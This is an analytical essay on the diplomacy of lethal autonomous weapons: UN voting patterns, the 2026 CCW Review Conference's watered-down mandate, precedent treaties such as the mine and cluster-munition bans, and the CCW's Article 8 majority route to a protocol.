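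An arms industry does not necessarily make a government oppose rules. A small firm that depends on exports benefits from knowing what its customers may legally buy. Estonia has the best-known robotics company of the three countries, and it supported the 2025 text most fully, though three countries are too few to establish a pattern.

### Armed drones, Russia and small missions

Mali voted against the first resolution in both the committee and the plenary in 2023. Niger voted against it in the committee, according to Computer Weekly, and abstained in the plenary seven weeks later. Madagascar and South Sudan abstained only in the plenary. A year later Mali, Niger and Madagascar voted in favour, according to the UN General Assembly's roll call. None of the four seems to have published its reasons.

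A desire to protect new drones would explain very little about how these governments voted. Mali began receiving Turkish TB2s in December 2022, Niger had received some earlier that year, and both armies use them against jihadist groups. But the TB2 is a piloted drone, and the Assembly was only asking for a report about a different kind of weapon. Burkina Faso, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Morocco, Nigeria, Somalia and Togo have also bought TB2s, yet none of them voted against or abstained in 2023, and all seven voted for the 2025 text in committee. Mali added a larger Turkish drone, the Akıncı, at around the time it began voting in favour. Madagascar had no known armed drones in 2023, and a UN arms embargo covered South Sudan.

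Alignment with Russia is a more plausible explanation for Mali's vote. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, had been fighting alongside Mali's army since late 2021, and in February 2023 Mali was one of seven states to vote against an Assembly resolution calling on Russia to withdraw from Ukraine. Its vote on autonomous weapons that autumn is consistent with this alignment. But Russian forces were still in Mali in 2024 and 2025, when it voted for texts that Russia opposed. If Russia influenced the 2023 vote, it either did not try to influence the later ones or failed.

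Niger's votes fit this explanation less well. Russia's deputy defence minister visited Niger's new military rulers in early December 2023, between the two votes, and Niger then moved away from Russia's position. Russian instructors arrived in April 2024, and Niger voted in favour that December. Its 2023 votes are also hard to interpret because the ousted government and the new rulers both claimed Niger's UN seat after the July 2023 coup, and it is unclear who was instructing the delegation.

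A thinly staffed mission might vote without instructions or press the wrong button. Careful delegations make voting mistakes too. According to the UN General Assembly's 2025 record, Estonia abstained on one paragraph about nuclear disarmament and later said it had meant to vote in favour. Cabo Verde missed a vote on nuclear testing and later reported how it had intended to vote. But a mission with nobody in the room is recorded as absent, not abstaining, so short staffing alone cannot produce an abstention.

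Mali is very unlikely to have voted in error, since it voted against twice, seven weeks apart. An error is possible for Madagascar and South Sudan, which each abstained only once and have no recorded vote in the 2025 committee. Their records are consistent with either a delegate without instructions choosing the cautious option or a real change of mind.

### Burundi in 2025

Burundi moved in the opposite direction from Mali. It had neither opposed nor abstained on the earlier resolutions, but it abstained in the committee in November 2025 and voted against in the plenary on 1 December. It was the only state to join the five that had voted against in committee.

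Burundi's vote was probably deliberate. The same day, according to the United Nations, it also voted against the resolutions on military uses of AI and on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today reported that it had already opposed the military AI text in committee.

Loyalty to a major power does not explain Burundi's votes well either. Russia and the United States both opposed all three texts, so these votes can't show which of them Burundi was following, if either. On other subjects it voted against both, for example by supporting a nuclear disarmament resolution that they opposed. It also went further than Belarus, one of Russia's closest allies. Belarus abstained on the military AI text because the text did not clearly define its main concepts, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

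The pattern suggests that Burundi's government had decided on a position about military AI in general, but it does not seem to have explained that position publicly. Burundian soldiers serve with the UN in the Central African Republic, and Burundi's army has fought M23 in eastern Congo. The country therefore has reason to fear drones and perhaps to want them, which could support either vote.

### Fiji in 2024

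Fiji's abstention is the hardest to explain. Fiji is not a party to the CCW, so it had no seat of its own to protect in Geneva, and the New York consultations offered it an equal voice. It makes no autonomous weapons. It has sent soldiers to UN missions since 1978, a large commitment for a country with fewer than a million people.

Fiji sometimes votes with the United States when few others do. In 2025 it was one of six states, along with the United States and Israel, to oppose a resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. But on autonomous weapons it voted differently from the United States in both years, abstaining when the United States voted in favour and voting in favour when the United States voted against. Fiji did not explain its vote in the 2024 committee, unless it belonged to the group for which the United States spoke.

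Fiji's position was much clearer in 2025, when it voted for the whole text and for the paragraphs on the Secretary-General's treaty calls and on completing the elements. It also voted for the paragraph recalling the New York consultations, a year after abstaining on the resolution that set them up.

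## The 2026 Review Conference of the weapons convention in Geneva

Voting for a resolution in New York does not commit a government to negotiate, so the states that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons had to make their case again in Geneva. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their Seventh Review Conference there from 16 to 21 November 2026. These conferences take place about every five years and can open negotiations on a new protocol. More than half of the 128 parties had asked for negotiations, but the CCW decides by consensus, and Russia and the United States were opposed. The conference gave experts a two-year mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide whether that instrument would be binding.

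### From 42 states to 76

The coalition grew inside the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which had been drafting elements of a possible instrument under its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. In September 2025 Brazil read the group a statement on behalf of 42 states. They called the chair's rolling text unfinished but a "sufficient basis" for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025) calls this a highlight of a week otherwise spent on technical matters such as the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

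Brazil submitted the statement again that November, now for 44 states, as a working paper for the parties' annual meeting. Stop Killer Robots noted that some of these states had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons and others were among those the weapons could harm most. That mix made it harder to dismiss the coalition as governments with nothing to give up. But the annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The president, from Uganda, had taken the job on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Delegates skipped the general debate, so they never discussed the paper there.

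Support for negotiations on the basis of the text grew quickly in 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 46 states that had backed them by the end of 2025. Another 26 did so at the expert group's session in March 2026, and four more at its last session, which began on 31 August. Of these 76 states, 70 are parties to the convention, or 55 per cent of its membership.

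The monitors count a state if it spoke for itself or joined a group's statement. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, also links the rise in March to African states joining as a group, so many of the 26 probably never took the floor. Joining a group statement does not help a state much with the drafting. Automated Decision Research separately recorded 26 countries that spoke five times or more in March. Of those it names, none is African and Cuba is the only Caribbean island. Thirteen of these frequent speakers supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. The states that argued most over the text were therefore much more evenly divided than the overall count suggests.

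### The text that the experts agreed in September

On 4 September, the last day of the expert group's mandate, diplomats still doubted that the group would agree on anything because of American and Russian opposition, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister then announced an agreement by 128 countries, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That is every party to the convention, though only 53 states had spoken in the formal meetings by the morning of 4 September.

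In den Bosch described the result the following week to a committee preparing the Review Conference, whose proceedings are in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts had agreed on:

- a description of which weapons the text covers;
- an affirmation that the laws of war apply to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of human judgement and control, so that attacks comply with the law;
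- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand its use and likely effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The report's prohibitions appear to restate existing law. Russia welcomed the report, but told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions or restrictions. It would be unlikely to welcome a report that contained new ones. In November, campaigners were still asking for a ban on weapons that target people.

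The requirement of human control is the most useful part for states whose soldiers may be exposed to these weapons. A commander who has to understand what a munition is likely to do has a reason not to send one that seeks out armoured vehicles along a road used by UN patrols. However, Russia told the meeting that each state should decide what form control takes. Each army would then judge its own conduct, and a troop-contributing state whose patrol had been hit could not point to a shared standard.

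Several provisions disappeared during the final week. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post investigation which found that American and Russian representatives had removed safeguards on ethics and oversight. The Post based its findings on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria's delegate gave a similar account without naming countries, saying that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

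The 76 states endorsed versions of the text that were under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the cuts. No comparable count seems to exist for the version that the experts adopted. Austria was disappointed with that version but still wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations. Others praised it without wanting a treaty. Türkiye called the elements "a solid basis" for a future mandate, according to the United Nations, but in November diplomats listed it among the states resisting binding rules.

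After 30 days of formal meetings in three years, the experts left the main question to the Review Conference. They recommended that it "consider and endorse" the elements without prejudging what kind of instrument these might become, and that it decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### What governments proposed for November

Governments arrived with very different ideas of what should come next. Peru's ambassador chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, and Peru's route to a protocol became the main proposal. Some wanted to go faster. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR, reports that the ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year, with the support of Guterres and Pope Leo.

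| Proposal | Supporters | Time allowed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a protocol quickly | About a dozen states, reportedly including Austria, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Yes |
| Negotiate a protocol | Peru, with a clear majority early in the week | Two years | Yes |
| A "hybrid document" | France | None reported | In part |
| An "international instrument" | Germany | None reported | Left open |
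| Talks on voluntary guidelines | United States | Five years | No |
| Further discussion by experts | Russia | None reported | No |

Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of the push for a binding protocol. None of the seven is a major military power, though three (Belgium, Brazil and Mexico) are not small by most measures. Panama, which has no army, is the clearest example of a small state near the centre of these negotiations.

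Britain is often grouped with France and Germany in the middle of the debate over binding rules. In September its delegate asked for "a way forward that can command broad support" and did not mention a treaty. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye resisted binding rules along with the United States. The French and German proposals were closer to compromise, but neither would have guaranteed that the rules on the most dangerous weapons were binding.

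The American plan would have produced a voluntary document by about the time of the next Review Conference in 2031. Russia, by contrast, had said in September that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions", and it argued that existing law was sufficient. It also cited its own 2024 working paper, in which it had said that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The two positions had the same effect, because either government could block a binding protocol alone.

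### The dispute over observers

The conference nearly stalled before it reached any of these proposals. CCW meetings have long allowed observers to speak. The European Union has attended as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, describes the conditions Russia set for observers on 12 and 13 November, at the annual meetings of two of the convention's protocols. Observers would speak in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole slot would end. Ireland, which held the EU's rotating presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany argued that it would override the powers of the conference president. The United States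 and Panama also objected.

Both meetings closed without adopting an agenda because nobody would give way in an argument about Ukraine. The meetings were supposed to review what countries are doing about mines, booby traps and unexploded munitions, so the countries affected by those weapons lost that review.

On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda in the same way, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, got around the veto by continuing informally, as the parties had done in 2024. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, which left the conference without a mandate to review the convention. The parties still approved a final document.

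Russia's target was the EU, but the EU probably lost least, because all 27 of its members are parties and could speak for themselves in the informal talks. A state outside the convention can be heard in Geneva only as an observer, and Stanciuc reports that Russia kept observers out of those talks. Most accounts concentrate on organisations, so it is unclear whether the governments of non-parties could follow the informal meetings. If they could not, the exclusion covered 67 UN members, including half of the ten largest suppliers of peacekeepers. Even if they could, the last rounds of drafting took place behind closed doors, whereas an official in Kathmandu could have watched a formal session online or read the transcript the next day.

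Small states that belong to the convention get much of their legal advice on autonomous weapons from the ICRC and campaign groups, which are also observers. So a delegate with no specialist at home had fewer people to ask what a "framework protocol" was.

Some of the blame may belong to the EU. Rauf said many delegations regard it as a "disruptive actor" and hypocritical, because it speaks out on Ukraine and has been comparatively quiet about Gaza. A promise to speak only about weapons might have deprived Russia of its pretext. But Russia's terms would have let any party silence every observer, including the ICRC, and such a rule would have been difficult to remove once accepted. Refusing those terms was reasonable, even though observers ended the week with less than the poor slot Russia had offered.

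### How the campaign counted 98 states

In the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they would make up 77 per cent of its 128 members, enough to pass a decision in a body that required a two-thirds majority.

The headline suggests firmer support than the count behind it shows. Jurist describes the same figure as states "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument, and being open to negotiating an instrument is a weaker position than supporting one. A government may be willing to join negotiations because it expects to remove the clauses it dislikes, or because it does not want to be the one that objects.

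Earlier counts by the campaign and its monitors are hard to compare because they measured different things. The 70 parties counted in September had accepted a particular text as the basis for negotiations, but some had never said the result should be binding. The campaign's total of 130 states covers support voiced in any forum, and many of those states are outside the convention. The figure of 98 concerns positions in November 2026. The rise from 70 to 98 in eleven weeks therefore does not show that 28 governments changed their minds.

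The count probably draws on joint statements, as the September one did, so it would include governments that never spoke. The week's informal format also makes the count harder for outsiders to check. Even if a quarter of the 98 were only being polite, the other 74 would still be more than half of the parties. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) also found a clear majority for a binding protocol early in the week. No plausible correction would make the supporters a minority, and under consensus the difference between 74 and 98 has no formal effect.

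### How the mandate shrank

Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, gives the most detailed public account of the drafting. The table shows the wording from midweek to Saturday morning.

| Time | What the parties were asked to agree |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
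| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol |
| Later that night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
| Later still | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
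| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

On Thursday evening the disputed words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that someone has not accepted. One version of the text would have limited the experts mostly to clarifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary", a condition that favours those who say new rules are unnecessary.

Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" puzzled people because the CCW is itself a framework treaty. France's idea of a mixed document, or something very like it, came up during the night, and the final wording is close to Germany's "international instrument". Ideas that began as compromises between a treaty and no treaty became steps toward a weaker outcome.

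Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Whether or not it is true, such a claim is effective in late-night talks, because nobody can persuade a delegate who lacks the authority to agree. More oddly, Russia also refused to accept the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in a CCW mandate, although it is a party to the treaty, whose full name is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons.

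Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria made concessions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. They were at a disadvantage from the start because, if the conference failed, the states that wanted a treaty would lose the expert group, while those that did not want one would lose very little. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

### What the experts now have to do

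The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. According to Jurist, it must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The group reports in 2028, and the parties then decide.

"Elaborate" is a normal word for writing a treaty, though campaigners and reporters have made much of the change from "negotiate". In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. However, the cybercrime mandate specified a convention, and the committee could settle disputed points by a two-thirds vote after it had tried to reach consensus. The autonomous weapons mandate does not specify a convention or allow such a vote.

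The words "by consensus" therefore matter more than the verb. The experts must draft by consensus, so one party can keep out any clause. They will also need consensus to recommend a legal form, and the parties will need it again when they decide. In practice the three stages are a single obstacle, because the same governments will be present at each. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, but the mandate does not rely on it. The outcome depends on whether Russia and the United States change their positions by 2028.

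If the experts cannot agree on the legal form, they may leave the choice to the parties, as they did in September. The parties would then have a finished text but no agreement on its legal form. A small state could still use the text, for example by asking a supplier to confirm that a weapon meets the text's standards or by writing those standards into national law, but it could not hold a neighbour to them.

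The parties also dropped the reference to bans. Thöni nonetheless told AFP that the process should work out "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He was describing the two-tier approach without the words that Russia removed. The experts can follow Thöni's reading because nothing in the mandate forbids prohibitions, but Russia can reply that the parties removed the reference to them on purpose.

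### What small states won and lost

Switzerland's foreign ministry and Thöni called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement".

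Thöni, the ICRC and the campaigners agree on most of the facts but judge the mandate by different standards. Thöni compares it with what the consensus rule would allow, and perhaps with the collapse that seemed possible on Monday. The ICRC and the campaigners compare it with the binding rules they wanted within a year or two. A conference president has reason to present any agreed text as progress, and campaigners have reason to stress urgency. The campaigners' comparison seems more relevant to states that may face these weapons, because a mandate protects nobody while armies are buying them.

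Løvold goes further and writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. This is true of their veto but overstates the rest. Russia had wanted a forum for discussion, but the experts now have to produce an instrument, whereas the previous mandate asked only for elements of one and "other possible measures". The United States had wanted five years and a voluntary outcome, but it got two years, and the outcome is undecided. These changes are small, but the majority apparently had some effect, even without a vote.

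Small states lost the commitment to a binding result, which most of them wanted, and the reference to prohibitions. They also face another two years of sessions in Geneva, which will require as much travel and staff time from a small ministry as before, with no more certainty about the result. If the new group meets as often as the old one, it will meet for 20 days in all.

The pro-treaty states may also have given away some leverage. According to Le Poidevin, In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere if the CCW failed. A complete failure in November would have made that easier to justify. Now a hesitant government can say that the experts should finish first, and Rauf expects any move to another forum to depend on how they do. But the coalition had little time to prepare an alternative, and a government that walked out in November would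 have had to explain rejecting a two-year process with a reporting date. Accepting the mandate was probably the better choice, if its supporters treat 2028 as a deadline.

Non-parties such as Nepal and Ghana could join in the two years before the parties decide in 2028. A state becomes a party six months after it deposits its papers with the UN, and it must accept at least two of the existing protocols. Membership would give Nepal or Ghana a place in the informal meetings, where Russia could not treat them as observers. It would not let either of them outvote Russia, but a rival bloc would have to take their votes into account if the parties ever decided by majority.

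## Treaties made without the major powers, and the convention's majority route

Under the November 2026 mandate, any party can block a binding instrument until at least 2028. Since 1997, groups of mostly small and middle-sized states have completed treaties on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear weapons after consensus talks failed. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to act outside the CCW. Article 8 of the CCW provides a majority procedure, but no one seems ever to have used it to call a conference.

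### Four treaties that followed failed talks

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes how governments made three of the four treaties and recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons. Because the report argues for this approach, it is more reliable on procedure than on results.

In the mid-1990s a CCW review conference produced only a weak protocol on mines. In October 1996 Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa of 75 states that favoured a ban, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Only states that had signed a declaration committing them to finish a treaty that year could negotiate the final text in Oslo, while others could observe. The United States asked for a geographic exception and looser definitions. Because states could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, the United States could not insist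 on these changes, and it did not join. In December, 121 states signed the treaty.

Norway copied the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It announced its own process on the last day of the CCW's 2006 review conference, which had refused to open negotiations. Five conferences followed in 15 months. The lead states wrote the drafts themselves and avoided the square brackets that slowed the Geneva talks in November 2026.

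The General Assembly required the negotiators of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for exporting conventional weapons, to work by consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text, and five days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. But this is a poor precedent for overruling the United States, which voted in favour. The majority overruled three isolated governments, and the text already contained the concessions made to keep the major powers involved.

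The General Assembly voted by majority in 2016 to call a conference on a nuclear ban. The conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The Netherlands voted against, and under a consensus rule it could have blocked the treaty alone.

| Treaty | Forum | Decision rule | Lead states | Notable outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban, 1997 | Conferences hosted by governments | Two-thirds, never used | Canada, with Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and others | China, Russia, United States |
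| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Conferences hosted by governments | Two-thirds, never used | Norway, with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru | China, Russia, United States |
| Arms trade, 2013 | UN conferences, then the Assembly | Consensus, then a vote | Argentina, Australia, Britain, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan and Kenya | India, Russia, United States (signed, never ratified) |
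| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Conference called by the Assembly | Two-thirds, used | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa | All nine nuclear-armed states and all of NATO |

Austria, Ireland and Mexico, which helped to lead three of these efforts, are among the seven states that asked the CCW for a protocol in October 2026. Of the other four, Belgium, Brazil and New Zealand each helped to lead one effort, and only Panama is new to the role. The seven proposed 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). That would probably have been long enough, since the final talks on mines took less than three weeks and the nuclear conference met for about four.

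The group does not include Canada or Norway, which started the two independent processes. Such a process needs funding. Norway paid for delegates from poorer countries to travel to the cluster munition talks, but no government seems to have publicly offered to do the same for autonomous weapons.

### Did the outsiders change?

Parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million mines, but the treaty's effect on states outside it is harder to judge. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines has nearly stopped, and the United States, which has not joined, laid almost none in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. However, the United States had halted its exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the public campaign may deserve more credit than the law. American policy has also changed repeatedly. President Obama limited the use of the mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014,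 President Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. In 2024 Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine, a party to the ban. Russia, which is also outside the treaty, has laid mines across Ukraine on a vast scale.

The record on cluster munitions is similar. In 2022 Human Rights Watch reported that no party had used them since the treaty's adoption, and that many of the 47 countries outside the treaty that had stocks were phasing them out. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved. But the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, and both Russia and Ukraine have used them heavily in their war.

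China abstained in the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty but joined in 2020, the clearest case of a major power joining later. The United States, by contrast, renounced its signature in 2019. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has visibly changed its arsenal because of the nuclear ban treaty.

States outside these treaties seem to have held back mainly while they had little need of the weapons. Restraint weakened when a large war made mines and cluster munitions useful again, even among some parties, as the Baltic withdrawals from the mine treaty show. This is a bad sign for limits on autonomous weapons, which armies find more useful every year.

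### Norm entrepreneurs and critical states

The standard theory of how such norms spread comes from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. In the first of three stages, "norm entrepreneurs", who may be individuals, campaign groups or governments, persuade some states to accept a new standard. Once enough states have done so, others follow in a "cascade", partly to protect their reputations. Finally, states come to take the standard for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have accepted the standard, which would be about 64 today.

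By that count, autonomous weapons are well past the tipping point, with 130 countries on record in favour of a binding instrument. But the theory also requires the support of "critical states", without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical to the mine ban, but Britain and France were, because they made them. Their decision to support the ban in 1997 may have helped set off that year's cascade. No comparable maker of autonomous weapons has yet led the push for a treaty. The nearest candidates are France, which proposed a partly binding document in November, and Germany, which wanted to leave the question open.

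Christine Ingebritsen's *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) applies the idea to small states, arguing that the militarily weak Scandinavian countries have gained influence by setting standards on the environment, aid and the peaceful settlement of conflicts. Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) goes further, arguing that treaties such as the mine ban also put pressure on states that have not joined, because those states must justify themselves when others judge them by the new standard. American policy on mines fits this account fairly well until about 2020.

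Much of this research focuses on campaigns that produced a treaty, so it probably overstates how often small states succeed. It also fits Norway and Canada, which had money and large diplomatic services, better than Sierra Leone and Kiribati, which lack them.

Countries of the global South also led early calls for a ban on autonomous weapons. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a large army, was the first state to call for one, in 2013. By late 2018 campaigners listed 28 states in favour, of which only Austria and the Holy See were European. Ingvild Bode's *Norm-making and the Global South* (2019) treats the African, Asian and Latin American governments in the Geneva talks as makers of the emerging norm, despite their uneven participation. Pakistan was still pressing in November 2026, when it told the review conference that its decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention",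 according to Løvold.

### What Article 8 provides

The UN's published text of the convention does not contain the word "consensus". The parties' meetings work by consensus under their own procedures and practice. Article 8(2) sets out a separate way to make a protocol.

Any single party may propose a new protocol "at any time", so the mandate for 2027 and 2028 does not prevent it. The protocol must cover a category of conventional weapon that no existing protocol covers. Every party has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention as a separate subject for a decade, so an opponent would have a weak case in objecting that autonomy is a function found in many weapons, some of them already covered, such as mines.

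The proposal goes to the UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary, or official keeper. The Secretary-General must notify all the parties and ask whether they want a conference. If a majority agrees, and at least eighteen parties do, the Secretary-General cannot refuse and "shall promptly convene a conference to which all States shall be invited".

Stop Killer Robots takes the cautious reading that the majority needed to call a conference is 65 of the 128 parties. On that reading, the minimum of eighteen is now irrelevant, though it was a high bar when the convention had only about twenty parties. One could instead argue that the text requires only a majority of those who reply, with eighteen as a safeguard against a tiny turnout. Then 40 replies in favour and 30 against would be enough. A conference called on that basis would face a legal challenge from the start, so the sponsors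 would be wise to get 65 parties to agree.

Article 8(2) would give non-parties a larger role than they have now. The conference may agree on a protocol "with the full participation of all States represented", whereas only parties may adopt amendments to the convention itself. Nepal or Ghana could therefore help write the protocol without joining the convention, though each would have to join before the protocol could bind it. The protocol would enter into force six months after twenty states had accepted it.

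Review conferences are held under a different paragraph, 8(3), according to a United Nations document on the convention's review conferences. The paragraph describes non-parties as observers but allows all states represented to "participate fully" in considering new protocols. A non-party government shut out of talks on a protocol at the next review conference would have a reasonable complaint, though its opponents could reply that informal meetings do not count as the conference.

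### How would the conference decide?

The campaigners are right about who can call the conference and who can attend, but they leave out how it would make decisions. Article 8 requires only that the conference adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". By most accounts, the 1980 conference that wrote the convention adopted its texts by consensus, without a vote. If "manner" refers to that practice, every state at an Article 8 conference would have a veto, including states outside the convention, and the majority would again face the vetoes it was trying to escape.

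The phrase may instead mean only that a diplomatic conference must formally adopt the protocol, as one did in 1980. The conference could then choose its own rules. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

This broader reading seems better to me, because it would be odd to let a majority call a conference and then let one state block any result. Others could reply that the drafters intended this, since the convention's preamble stresses the participation of "militarily significant States". No court is likely to settle the point. The conference would decide it in its first days, when it adopted its rules of procedure. Russia has already shown that it can hold up an agenda for a long time, so a majority would have to be ready to outvote it from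 the start.

### Are there 65 votes?

If all 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in November are parties, the sponsors could lose 33 and still have the 65 they need. The firmer count is the 70 parties that had backed negotiations by September, and the proposal would fail if it lost six of them.

The pledges also differ slightly from a request for an Article 8 conference. The joint statement from Brazil that many of the pledging governments endorsed referred to "negotiations within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research. An Article 8 conference is within the CCW, but some governments will have understood the phrase to include the consensus rule. Writing to the Secretary-General in favour of a conference that the United States opposes also takes more courage than joining a group statement.

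Silence helps a proposal to pass under consensus, but under Article 8 a party that does not answer the letter has not agreed. The Assembly's votes in 2025 give a rough idea of the losses to expect. About 15 per cent of the states that supported the resolution as a whole did not vote for its paragraph about completing the elements. The same percentage loss would reduce 98 supporters to 83, but it would reduce 70 to 60. The sponsors would therefore need to get written agreement from many of the newer, less committed supporters.

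There seems to be no public record of any government proposing an Article 8 conference since November. The treaty's supporters have just accepted a two-year mandate, so proposing a conference immediately would look inconsistent. They could still quietly ask each of the 98 how it would respond to a proposal.

### Three routes compared

A conference called by the General Assembly and an independent process like the one for mines are the main alternatives to Article 8.

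| | Article 8 conference | Assembly mandate | Independent process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Written agreement of 65 parties | A vote of UN members | An invitation from a willing government |
| Who takes part | All states | All states, including opponents | States that accept the aim; others observe |
| Decision rule | Disputed | Set by the mandate or the conference; two-thirds in 2017 | Set by the participants; two-thirds in 1997 and 2008 |
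| Who can become bound | Parties to the CCW | Any state | Any state |
| Main weakness | Possible veto | Objectors can try to dilute the mandate | Needs a rich host and looks less official |

For small states that have not joined the CCW, the Assembly looks like the best route. They already have a vote and a mission in New York, and they could join the treaty directly. Kmentt, one of the architects of the nuclear ban, argues that "one single forum is not enough" for the subject. But sponsors in the Assembly have preferred large majorities to strong texts, and a mandate to negotiate would force them to choose between the two. Small delegations also rely on campaigners and the ICRC, who in 2017 had to stay out of the closed meetings where delegates finished the text of the nuclear ban.

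An independent process can keep out states that want to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch argues that this doesn't make the result less legitimate, noting that in 2022 the mine ban treaty had 164 parties and the CCW had 126. It adds that negotiating elsewhere doesn't end the talks in Geneva. In their 2019 principles, the CCW parties called the convention "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which leaves room for others.

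Another possibility is to wait until 2028 and take whatever text the experts produce to the Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did with theirs. This would be cheap and quick, but the text would already have been through two years of consensus drafting. The September 2026 report no longer referred to design and development, and its drafters had narrowed its scope to the laws of war, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Sponsors of any other route could start from an earlier, fuller draft.

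A CCW protocol would have another effect that governments rarely discuss, on wars against states that have not joined it. Under Article 7, parties that have accepted a protocol stay bound "in their mutual relations" when an enemy has not accepted it. Unless the new protocol provided otherwise, Estonia would probably not have to apply it against Russia. Unlike the mine ban, which applies in all circumstances, such a protocol could therefore reassure the Baltic governments. But a party could also lawfully ignore it when fighting a state that had not joined, and many of the small states most exposed to these weapons might not have joined.

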